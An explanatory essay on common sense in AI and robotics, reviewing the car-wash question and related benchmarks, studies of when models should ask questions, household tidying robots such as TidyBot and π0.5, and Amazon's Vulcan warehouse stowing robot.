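Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Five models chose driving every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. The reasons given for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some of the right answers also relied on poor reasoning, as when Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended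 driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, giving them two buttons to choose from, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Only seven of the models did better. Many of the people who chose walking probably answered without thinking, since they would be unlikely to leave the car behind if they were actually going to wash it.

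The question soon lost some of its value as a test, though some chatbots still failed it. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says that it no longer works, because people discussed it on Reddit and "it's been learned". Her claim is too sweeping, because when the blogger chorrocks tried a version of the question 51 times on various chatbots in May 2026, for *The Carwash Test, Part II*, 21 of the answers were plainly wrong. Most of the GPT models he tried got it right only with extended reasoning switched on. DeepSeek R1, which had failed in April, passed, while Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. These are mostly single attempts, so some of the changes may be luck.

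Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can answer "drive" to the car wash question because the car has to be there, or merely because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. Asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes these two explanations, because walking is now the better answer. They wrote 100 new pairs of everyday questions in which changing a word or two reverses the right choice. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", and only the couch is too heavy to carry. Elazar and colleagues had scored pronoun questions in pairs for much the same reason.

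The score for a model is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it makes the choice that the hidden condition requires when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it makes the same choice after the researchers have removed the condition. A model that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0. A model that is always right gets 1 − 0 = 1. The table gives some of the results, with differences calculated before rounding.

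| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Difference (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a hidden condition, but in 18 per cent of its answers to the altered questions it acted on one that wasn't there. Of the ten models in the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the raters, and the raters' score is inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four of the five raters agreed. The models did worst when something had to be physically present, as at the car wash. They chose correctly in 73 per cent of those cases, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of hidden condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across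 the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

The strongest models' success carries over to fresh questions, though with some false alarms, while that of others plainly doesn't. Li and colleagues also looked at how seven openly available models arrive at their answers. They measured how strongly each model favoured walking to the car wash, and to a coffee shop, as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference to someone who has grasped that the car must be at the car wash. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only made it lower throughout. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, did answer the car-wash question correctly, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres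 away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

This is better evidence for Marcus and Davis than any list of absurd mistakes. In these models, the need for the car is only one influence among several, and a short enough distance can outweigh it. An explicit model of the situation would make the car a requirement. But the experiment needed exact probabilities from inside the models, so it doesn't cover the leading commercial ones.

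Changing the instructions has helped less than it first seemed to. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the original question from 0 to 85 per cent by making it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. Describing the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30 per cent. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method worked 100 times out of 100 by itself on the newer Sonnet 4.6, but at most 30 per cent of the time inside the longer instructions of a working product. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models and found a small but reliable improvement in just one of the twelve combinations. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main object or place in the question was missing, it acted on conditions that were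 not present 31 percentage points more often, a harm that a test made up only of trick questions would have missed.

### Having a fact and using it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the information that a car has to be there to get washed, or it may have that information and not use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They assembled 1,145 requests that each rest on an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and included numbers to prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8 per cent of cases. Eight of the 12 did so in less than 30 per cent.

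We can learn little about ordinary use from those percentages, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed. How the models handled the relevant fact is more informative. In 44 per cent of all cases, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised the impossibility and still went along with the request. When the researchers asked about the fact in such cases without the misleading task around it, models could often supply it.

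Brachman and Levesque had drawn the same distinction between storing facts and using them at the right moment. The result is compatible with Marcus and Davis's view that these models lack a reliable way to check a plan against the facts they have stored. It is evidence against the idea that the models just haven't learned how spoons and rain work.

DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 99 per cent of the hidden conditions in the paired questions but avoided only 14.4 per cent of Wu and colleagues' traps. Part of the gap must come from how Wu and colleagues chose their requests. Another likely cause is that the paired questions include the right action as one of two options, while each trap is a request for a plan, with no mention that a plan might not exist.

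### Asking for the missing fact

Anyone can work out that the car must be at the car wash. Other missing facts are impossible to work out, and the only sensible response is to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

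and nobody can find y without asking for x₀. QuestBench covers only underspecified problems of this kind, and not instructions with several readings. The right question is one whose answer would make the problem solvable. Every incomplete problem in QuestBench needs exactly one question, which the model has to pick from a list, and the list also offers the choice of asking nothing.

The best models picked the correct option more than 90 per cent of the time in school mathematics. The top score was 49.9 per cent in logic puzzles about a person's character traits and 47.3 per cent in planning how to stack blocks. Those two tasks offered about 40 options on average, so these scores are far better than guessing. But a simple program that searched methodically through the rules, up to ten steps deep, scored 99.8 per cent on the logic puzzles and 93.9 per cent on the blocks.

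The models could solve the logic puzzles but had trouble identifying what was missing from them. Once the researchers had filled in the missing fact, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 puzzles, yet it had picked the right question to ask for only 37.4 per cent of them. In the planning problems, models seldom chose "not sure" even when the researchers offered it as an answer. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The more useful finding is that a model can be able to solve a problem and still fail to notice what it lacks, because a high score on complete problems would hide this failure.

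QuestBench also doesn't account for the burden that questions place on users. Some people suggested that a chatbot should respond to the car-wash question by asking why the user was going there. Chris Hay of IBM told IBM Think that this "would get annoying really quickly". When chorrocks tried Mistral's research mode, it replied with four questions and no recommendation.

A rough rule is that a machine should ask a question when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the nuisance of being asked. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the grey bracket on the shelf belongs to the boiler, and that a new one costs £50. Throwing it away then costs £10 on average, which is enough to justify a question. Putting a mug on the wrong tier only wastes a few seconds of its owner's time, so the machine should guess. The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers come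 from common sense about boilers, mugs and what irritates people. A machine that couldn't estimate them could not work out when to ask, however good it was at choosing questions from a list.

### How far people agree about common sense

Most of these tests have an answer key, and their designers assume that nearly everyone would agree with it. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), written for the US defence research agency DARPA, adopts a definition of common sense as something nearly all people share "without need for debate". Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this assumption by asking people to judge several thousand statements, and found that people disagreed enormously, even about claims that look obvious.

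*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) applied the same approach to machines. It used 4,407 statements, each judged by about 23 people from a sample of 2,046. People said whether they agreed with each statement they were given and whether they thought most others would. In the sample, 89 per cent agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

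Nguyen and colleagues combine the two questions into a score for each statement. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that running a country takes experience. That gives a consensus of 73 per cent, on a scale where an even split counts as 0 and unanimity as 100. Since 21 of the 22 correctly expected most people to agree, awareness is 95 per cent. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

√(0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

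Statements of fact scored higher than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life. The researchers also split the participants randomly in half and scored every statement separately in each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

They then scored individuals by how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. Of 35 language models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 per cent of people. Most of the models were already old by 2026. A low score also probably doesn't always mean a lack of common sense. Claude 3 Opus rejected the saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. It lost credit for rejecting the saying, as would a person who found the saying glib.

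The car-wash question has a single right answer, even though more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey chose walking, because walking would leave the car dirty. Counting votes is useful there only to check that the wording is clear. No physical fact settles whether success is mostly a matter of showing up, so a model that matches the answer key on statements like that has only been shown to agree with whoever wrote the key. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of common-sense tests in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the supposedly correct labels.

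Reorganising a shelf involves both common sense and personal preference. Putting bleach within a toddler's reach is a mistake in any household, but whether the coffee grinder goes next to the mugs or the kettle depends on who lives there. If nine people in ten would approve of each of thirty placements, and their opinions on each object are independent, only about 4 per cent would approve of all thirty. Even a robot that tidied as well as a considerate guest would put something where the owner didn't want it, so a fair test of tidying has to distinguish a bad arrangement from one the owner would merely have done differently.

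## Tidying a shelf, a closet or a bedroom

Autor counted organising a closet among the tasks at which computers did worse than preschool children. To tidy a closet, a bedroom or the shelf of thirty objects, a robot has to decide where each object goes, which takes context and common sense, and then move it there without dropping it. Researchers have often tested these two abilities separately, so it is possible to see which one holds robots back.

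### Turning one person's habits into rules

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a wheeled robot with one arm that picks things up off the floor and puts them away according to its owner's habits. Some earlier systems made the owner name a place for every object, and others learned where an average household keeps things. TidyBot needs only a few examples from the owner, which it uses as follows:

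1. The owner types in where a few things go. For instance, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet.
2. The system rewrites these examples as lines of computer code and asks a language model, a version of GPT-3, to add a comment summarising them. The model writes that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
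3. The model extracts the categories from its summary, in this case light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing.
4. An overhead camera finds the nearest object on the floor. The robot drives up to it and takes a close-up picture, and an image-recognition network called CLIP picks the category that fits the picture best.
5. The model uses its summaries to choose a place for that category and to choose between setting the object down and tossing it. The robot does this and moves on to the next object.

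The team used 96 written scenarios to test how well the model decides where objects go. After summarising the examples, the model put 91.2 per cent of new objects where the owner wanted them. Without a summary, it got 78.5 per cent right. With a summary written by a person, it got 97.5 per cent right, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries. The summary also helps the robot recognise things. CLIP was right 95.5 per cent of the time when it chose among the summary's few categories, but only 52.3 per cent when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests.

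Without examples from the owner, the model scored 45.6 per cent. Each scenario had 3.5 possible places on average, so guessing would score about 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues found the model's choices sensible even where they differed from the owner's, so the low score isn't a failure of common sense.

In tests on a real robot, TidyBot put away 204 of 240 objects correctly, or 85 per cent. Of the other 36, the overhead camera missed 18, CLIP put 10 in the wrong category, and the robot made mistakes picking up or putting down 8. Given the category, the language model chose the right place every time. But the researchers had made the job easier by mounting cameras above the room and entering the position of every drawer and box beforehand. The robot also didn't have to work out what was out of place, because everything on the floor had to be put away.

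### Noticing what is out of place

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) set robots that problem in simulated homes a year before TidyBot. The robot has to explore an unfamiliar home with seven to ten loose objects, work out which three to five are in the wrong place, and find somewhere better. The researchers defined "better" by asking 372 people where they would expect to find 268 kinds of object in tidy and untidy rooms. A place counts as correct if more than half of the people asked about it said it was. Moving an object takes no skill, because it attaches to the robot on command.

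The robot used RoBERTa, the language model from the WinoGrande experiments, to judge where things belonged. With kinds of object absent from its training data, it got 23 per cent of objects into a correct place, and it got every object right in only 1 per cent of homes. Kant and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with perfect versions. Telling the robot where everything was raised its score from 23 to 32 per cent, and telling it what people considered correct raised the score to 65 per cent. With movement already handled, poor judgement about where things belong was therefore a bigger obstacle in 2022 than poor exploration. In some homes the robot found every misplaced object but moved none of them, and in others it moved things that were already in the right place.

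People's answers also varied. Even after the researchers dropped the two answers out of every ten that differed most from the rest, agreement was only fair to moderate for most objects. It was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in many different places.

### Reading an owner's preferences, or asking

In *Housekeep* the robot had to match the majority, but a robot in someone's home has to suit the people who live there. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) distinguish four reasons for keeping an object somewhere: it fits well there, its owner uses it often, it goes with the things around it, or people expect to find it there. A language model can learn from text what people expect, but a robot has to watch the owner or ask them to find out how often they use the coffee grinder.

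A test called PARSEC measures how well a program infers such preferences. For each of 72 people, the program sees five earlier arrangements of one piece of furniture and must complete a sixth. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) report that their system put 61 per cent of objects exactly where the person had. A version of TidyBot that saw only one of the earlier arrangements did so for 44 per cent.

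Their system combines a very small model with GPT-4. The small model learns each person's habits from the five arrangements alone and starts with no information about what a cup or a book is. By itself it scored 59 per cent, the same as a program built on GPT-4. The full system uses GPT-4 only when the small model barely favours one place over another, which happened for 23 per cent of objects, and it scored two points higher. On this test, general knowledge added little to a record of what the owner had done before, though a newer language model might add more. The score also counts every departure from the owner's arrangement as an error, although the owner might have been happy with some of them.

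Sometimes the right decision is to leave an object alone. Collin and Ayub tested this with 30 imaginary owners, some of whom wanted certain objects kept out of the room's furniture. The language model Llama 3.3 left such objects alone only 22 per cent of the time. Another language model generated the owners and their habits, so the result is weak evidence about real households, but it's a reason to test for such cases, which PARSEC doesn't include.

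If neither the room nor the owner's past behaviour contains the answer, the robot has to ask. *OntoPlan* (2026) includes a test with ten ambiguous household instructions. One was to put the coffee cups back where they originally were, now that the guests had left. The robot asked where that was. It failed when it got a fixed automatic reply and succeeded when a user told it that the cups belonged in the kitchen.

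Other researchers have studied when a robot should ask. The household agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has written instructions to search its memory for the owner's preferences, and to ask whenever a request contains a word such as "favorite" or mentions "that drink" when there are several. This rule depends on how the owner words the request, not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. *EgoAsk* (2026) compares robots that question people about their belongings while they tidy, question them afterwards, or leave them to volunteer the information. It allows at most three questions per object, so a shelf of thirty objects could still mean ninety questions.

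### From camera images to movements

For the physical part of the job, many robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control (teleoperation). At each moment in a recording, the network learns to predict the operator's next movement.

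Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It works in two stages, which correspond roughly to deciding and moving:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(s | o, g) × π(a | o, s)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the network assigns, o is what the robot observes through its cameras and joint sensors, and g is the overall instruction, such as "put away the dishes". The network first uses o and g to generate the next step, s, in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates a short run of movements, a, that fits the step and the current view. It does this by refining random numbers ten times into target positions for the arms, grippers and body, and target speeds for the wheeled base. The robot receives new targets 50 times a second.

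The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, captioned pictures, and questions and answers about images. Later, people also talked the robot through whole jobs one step at a time, so that the network would learn to choose sensible next steps.

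Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. The researchers report consistent success, but they scored the share of steps completed. Putting half the dishes in the sink scored about 50 per cent, so a robot could do well without often finishing the task. The instructions also specified where things should go, which left the robot little to decide except the order of the steps.

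Their best evidence of transfer, meaning success in places or with objects absent from the training data, comes from mock homes. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, and performance generally improved as the number rose. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one whose training included the test homes. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to the main household tasks, but it made the robot much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Some of what the network had learned from captions and questions evidently helped it act on requests for things it had never handled.

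### Tasks with complete instructions

If housework is hard for robots because people leave details unstated, robots should do well when someone states the details. BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities, states the goal as a logical condition that the finished room must meet, such as that every toy is in the box. Kant and colleagues created *Housekeep* partly because BEHAVIOR and similar tests specify the goal, so the robot doesn't have to infer what tidy means. A low score on BEHAVIOR therefore can't come from misreading a vague instruction, though it can come from poor planning or movement.

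Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. That is a poor result whatever the reason, but an overall failure rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from bad decisions and how many from clumsiness.

The "Robot Olympics", a set of everyday challenges that Benjie Holson proposed in a blog post, come closer to isolating the physical difficulty, because it is clear what the robot has to do in each task. The challenges have bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. The tasks include opening a lock with a key, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan.

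Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots completed gold tasks in three categories and silver tasks in the other two. The company trained a newer model, based on π0.6, separately for each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new recordings. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and completed 72 per cent of the steps. A comparison model trained on pictures and text, but without general robot training, never succeeded and completed 9 per cent of the steps. One of the two gold tasks the robots missed was impossible for them because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The company reported these results itself, but Holson chose the tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could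 do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought using a key would require a sense of touch.

The robots still failed about half the time at tasks whose instructions left out nothing important, so missing context can't be the main reason. Physical Intelligence gives an explanation closer to Polanyi's paradox. People don't write instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone can already do it and no one knows how to put it into words. Language models can't learn the skill from text, so a robot has to learn it from recordings of movement, which are much scarcer than text. On this account, tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle in housework than common sense, because people have written a lot about where things belong and why.

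The roboticist Ken Goldberg adds a physical reason in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*. If someone pushes a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns aside, and how it turns depends on tiny points of contact underneath that neither a person nor a camera can see. Goldberg thinks no sensor or theory will ever make this predictable. People don't need to predict it, because they put their fingers around the pencil so that it can't escape and then close their hand. A robot could do the same, but it has to correct its movements as the object shifts, and a small error can break a wine glass.

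### Home robots in 2026

In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots can do without human control. The survey rates each task on a five-step scale: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment, and production deployment. "Validated in lab" means that robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability. None of the six household tasks rated higher than that.

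| Task | Rating | What robots had and hadn't done |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 did every part in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the dishes, the storing and the surfaces |
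| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

The bedroom task's definition says the robot "may be shown or told where categories of items belong", which removes much of the interpretation that the argument about common sense is concerned with. For the shelf, this would be like the owner, with the child in mind, telling the robot that cleaning products go on the top tier. The robot would then only have to recognise the bleach as a cleaning product and lift it there. The rating fairly summarises how well robots can recognise and move things in a bedroom, but it is not evidence that they could work out where those things should go.

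Even a robot that appears to do all this may be under remote control. When Tesla's Optimus robots mixed drinks and chatted with guests at a public event in 2024, Tesla staff were operating them from nearby, according to Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024). 1X offers its Neo robot for $20,000, or $500 a month, but Rivière and Denain say its plant-watering demonstration does not appear to have been autonomous. Figure's robot, the Figure 03, tidied a sofa area, moving a laptop and putting toys away, but apparently in a controlled setting.

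Two companies had robots doing regular work for customers, though not in homes. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. Towels are among the easiest laundry to fold because they are all much alike. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months. The company says that people took over by remote control in many unusual cases, which means that those people supplied whatever common sense the job needed.

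Remote control shows what a robot's hardware can do. If a person can wash a pan through the robot's cameras and grippers, those parts are good enough for that job, and an autonomous robot that fails with the same parts has a control problem.

### Deciding and moving compared

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both parts on the same robots. They built a simulated copy of a real home and varied it to make 50 layouts. In one test, the robot receives information such as someone's taste in drinks and only has to touch the right object. In another, it receives clear instructions and has to carry out physical tasks, with credit for partial progress. In a third, it has to find the objects that need attention when no one has listed them. In the last, it has to manage a whole situation, such as tidying a room or preparing for guests, without a list of tasks. The table shows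 some of the scores out of 100.

| What controls the robot | Right object | Physical tasks | Finding what needs doing | Whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5, a vision-language-action model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing control programs | 38.3 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, writing control programs | 80.0 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing control programs and calling on InternVLA-A1.5 | 73.3 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 15.4 |

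The best score for choosing the right object, 80.0, is almost twice the best score for physical tasks. The real gap may be wider, because the robot has to reach an object to show that it has chosen it. GPT-6 Astra's score for choosing nearly doubled when it could use InternVLA-A1.5, a model that is very bad at choosing by itself. Most likely, Astra had often chosen the right object before but couldn't get the gripper to it.

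No system scored above 20.7 at tidying a room. Mao and colleagues found that the language models often gave suitable instructions, but that the robots then kept trying to move one object until time ran out. Results were similar in a smaller set of tests on a real robot. With GPT-6 Astra writing the control programs, the score for physical tasks fell from 35.8 in simulation to 33.0 on the real robot, and the score for whole situations fell from 8.7 to 6.0.

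Moving things is therefore now the main bottleneck in tidying. The language models of 2026 are much better than RoBERTa was at judging where things belong, but robots still can't reliably carry out their decisions. Deciding what to move isn't solved either. Even the best system found only 37 per cent of the objects that needed attention. Some of the misses must come from poor navigation, but others probably come from failing to recognise that an object was out of place.

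Anthropic found that a vision-language-action model does worse on tasks it can already do when a language model supervises it. The best recent supervisors lower its performance on those tasks only slightly, and they help it with tasks it can't do alone.

### Getting thirty objects right

Even a robot that handles single objects well may rarely finish a shelf without a mistake. If it gets each object right with probability p, and the errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that it gets all thirty right is

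P = p^30

A robot that places each object correctly 95 per cent of the time would finish a shelf of 30 objects without a mistake about 21 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would do so about 74 per cent of the time. To finish 95 shelves in 100 without a mistake, it would need to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time, or roughly one mistake in 600 objects. Kant and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why their robot so rarely tidied a whole home. With a 46 per cent chance of success on each of four objects, it would get all four right less than 5 per cent of the time.

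These assumptions may make the result look worse than it is. Errors tend to cluster, since a robot that can't grip glass will fail on every glass. For the same average reliability, clustering leaves more shelves with no errors. Robots can also try again. If a robot with 95 per cent reliability detected every failure and retried once with the same chance of success, its chance of finishing the shelf correctly would rise from 21 to 93 per cent. Current robots recover far less often. In the whole-situation tests, the best system recovered from about 39 per cent of its physical failures. At that recovery rate, the chance of finishing the shelf correctly would rise from 21 to only about 39 per cent.

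The robot also has to detect that something went wrong before it can try again. Its cameras can detect a cup that has fallen on the floor. But if it puts the bleach neatly on the bottom shelf, the image looks like success, and the robot has no reason to try again unless it takes into account that a child lives there.

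## Picking and stowing goods in warehouses

In 2014, large online retailers employed thousands of people to run and climb among warehouse shelves, collecting goods for orders. Autor wrote that these pickers had "no technologically viable or cost-effective robotic facsimile" because the job required too much flexibility, object recognition, dexterity and fine motor coordination, but robots now do part of it.

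### Moving the shelves instead of the goods

Autor used Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, as his example of what robots could do in a warehouse. Kiva's robots were motorised carts that drove under a rack of shelves, lifted it slightly and carried it to a worker. Software showed workers where on the racks to put each new item. When an order came in, the software sent the right rack to a picker and pointed a laser at the item to take.

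This layout removed almost all the variety of warehouse work from the robots' task. The floor was level, the racks were all alike, and a cart did the same thing whether its rack held books or shampoo. The software had chosen each item's place, so it could find the item without recognising it. People handled all the merchandise at the stations where they filled the racks and packed the orders. Autor presented this as environmental control, and noted that it made people's work less varied too.

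Most of Amazon's robots still do this kind of work. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, from the Chinese outlet 具身志 (2026), cites an interview in which Amazon's robotics head, Scott Dresser, said the company had more than a million robots in October 2026. Only a few thousand were arms that handle goods or packages.

### The picking competitions

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly robot competition to encourage research on handling the goods themselves. The first drew 26 teams, whose robots had to take items off a warehouse shelf without human control. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, call this a simplified version of filling an order.

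The 2016 competition had separate contests for picking and stowing (putting goods into storage). Team Delft won both, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Its robot stowed 11 of 12 items and dropped the last while handling another. Picking was much harder. Team Delft tied with PFN on points and won because it had made its first pick sooner. The ten best teams still scored 38 per cent more at picking on average than the year before, although the shelves were more cluttered.

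In the 2017 final the top five teams stowed about equally well, and picking again separated them. Every team slowed down because the items left on its list were the difficult ones and other objects often hid them. Many teams gave up early. The winning robot, described in *Cartman* (2017), was the only one to pick every available item on its list. It checked whether each grasp had worked and whether it had misidentified anything, and it kept searching until it uncovered the last item.

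The competitions used dozens of kinds of object, while a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million. By 2023 Amazon was using robot arms on a large scale to lift sealed packages out of piles. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program ranks the possible grasps, having learned from more than 394,000 earlier picks which ones tend to succeed. Robots took longer to handle loose goods on crowded shelves.

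### How Vulcan makes room for an item

Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot that picks and stows loose goods, in May 2025. It works on fabric racks that are moved by carts and divided into compartments about a foot square. Each compartment holds up to ten items on average. Elastic bands keep the items from falling out when the racks move, but they also get in the way of the robot's cameras and tools.

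Amazon compares the stowing tool to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. The ruler is a thin metal plank that pushes things aside, and the straightener is a pair of paddles that hold the new item. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, the company's technical paper, explain the process:

1. A person takes each new item out of a crate, checks it for damage, removes anything the robot can't take, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person supplies three robots, each with a wall of 32 slots where items wait.
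2. When a rack arrives, cameras photograph it. Neural networks trained to see through the bands map the outline and depth of the objects in each compartment.
3. The software estimates how much room each compartment has, and how much more the robot could make by pushing the contents together.
4. It then matches a waiting item to a compartment and chooses one of a fixed set of movements. Simply inserting the item is one of them, and sweeping the contents aside first is another.
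5. A foam disc turns the item to the right angle, and conveyor belts inside the paddles draw it into the grip. A second robot hooks the bands out of the way.
6. If the compartment needs more room, the robot slides the plank in beside the wall and pushes the contents sideways, while sensors measure the force. If the gap is still too narrow, the robot gives up and sends the item back to the waiting wall.
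7. Otherwise the belts feed the item into the gap, the bands close, and the cameras take another picture.

Picking uses a different tool, an arm with a camera and a suction cup. The system uses the camera to find the item and a good place to hold it, then to check that nothing else comes out with it.

The fourth step resembles reorganising a shelf, except that the software has a measure of "better", namely the number of items stowed per hour. One version of the software estimates how each possible move would change that number:

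expected rate = p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items the robot has stowed so far, T is the time it has taken, p is the chance that the move succeeds, and t₁ and t₀ are the times the move takes if it succeeds or fails. Suppose a robot has stowed 10 items in 150 seconds, a rate of 240 an hour. With the average times and success rates from Amazon's trial, inserting an item into free space would raise the expected rate to about 243, while sweeping first would lower it to about 232. Fetching a new rack also wastes about six seconds, so it makes sense to fill the free spaces first and sweep only when they run out. In a direct comparison, this version stowed 326 items an hour, while a simpler one that ranked movements by their past success stowed 308.

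### A hundred thousand attempts

The robots had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse by the time of the paper. Observers checked the results of the latest 100,000 attempts, all made with the simpler software.

| Result | All attempts | Into free space | After sweeping items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, but nothing dropped or damaged | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
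| Dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In four attempts out of five, the robots tried to put the item into free space. Sweeping often failed because a long, rigid item against the wall left no gap for the plank, or because something the cameras had missed jammed the contents. The robots dropped items in 3.8 per cent of all attempts. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, sagged and slid to the floor without pressing hard enough for the sensors to detect the problem. Bands that hadn't opened fully caused about a fifth of the drops, sometimes by flinging the item back out.

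These are failures of sight, touch and grip. The closest to a lapse of common sense was crushing light boxes, which a person would know to hold gently. The robots held everything with the same force, which caused a tenth of the damage, or roughly 24 cases in 100,000. Hudson and colleagues expect that using less force on light items would prevent most of these cases.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. One person can feed three robots, which together could stow about 670 items an hour. The saving in labour is smaller than these figures suggest, because people also have to repair the robots, pick up dropped items and stow the items the robots can't take.

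### How much of the work robots do

People stow more than 14 billion items a year for Amazon by hand, so half a million is a tiny share. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 per cent of the types of item the company stores. It uses Vulcan mainly for the top rows, which people need a stepladder to reach, and the rows just above the floor. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reported in June 2026 that Amazon would expand Vulcan's use in Europe, still for the top and bottom rows. Sparrow, another of Amazon's robot arms, picks goods from crates, but only from the top layer, according to The Robot Report.

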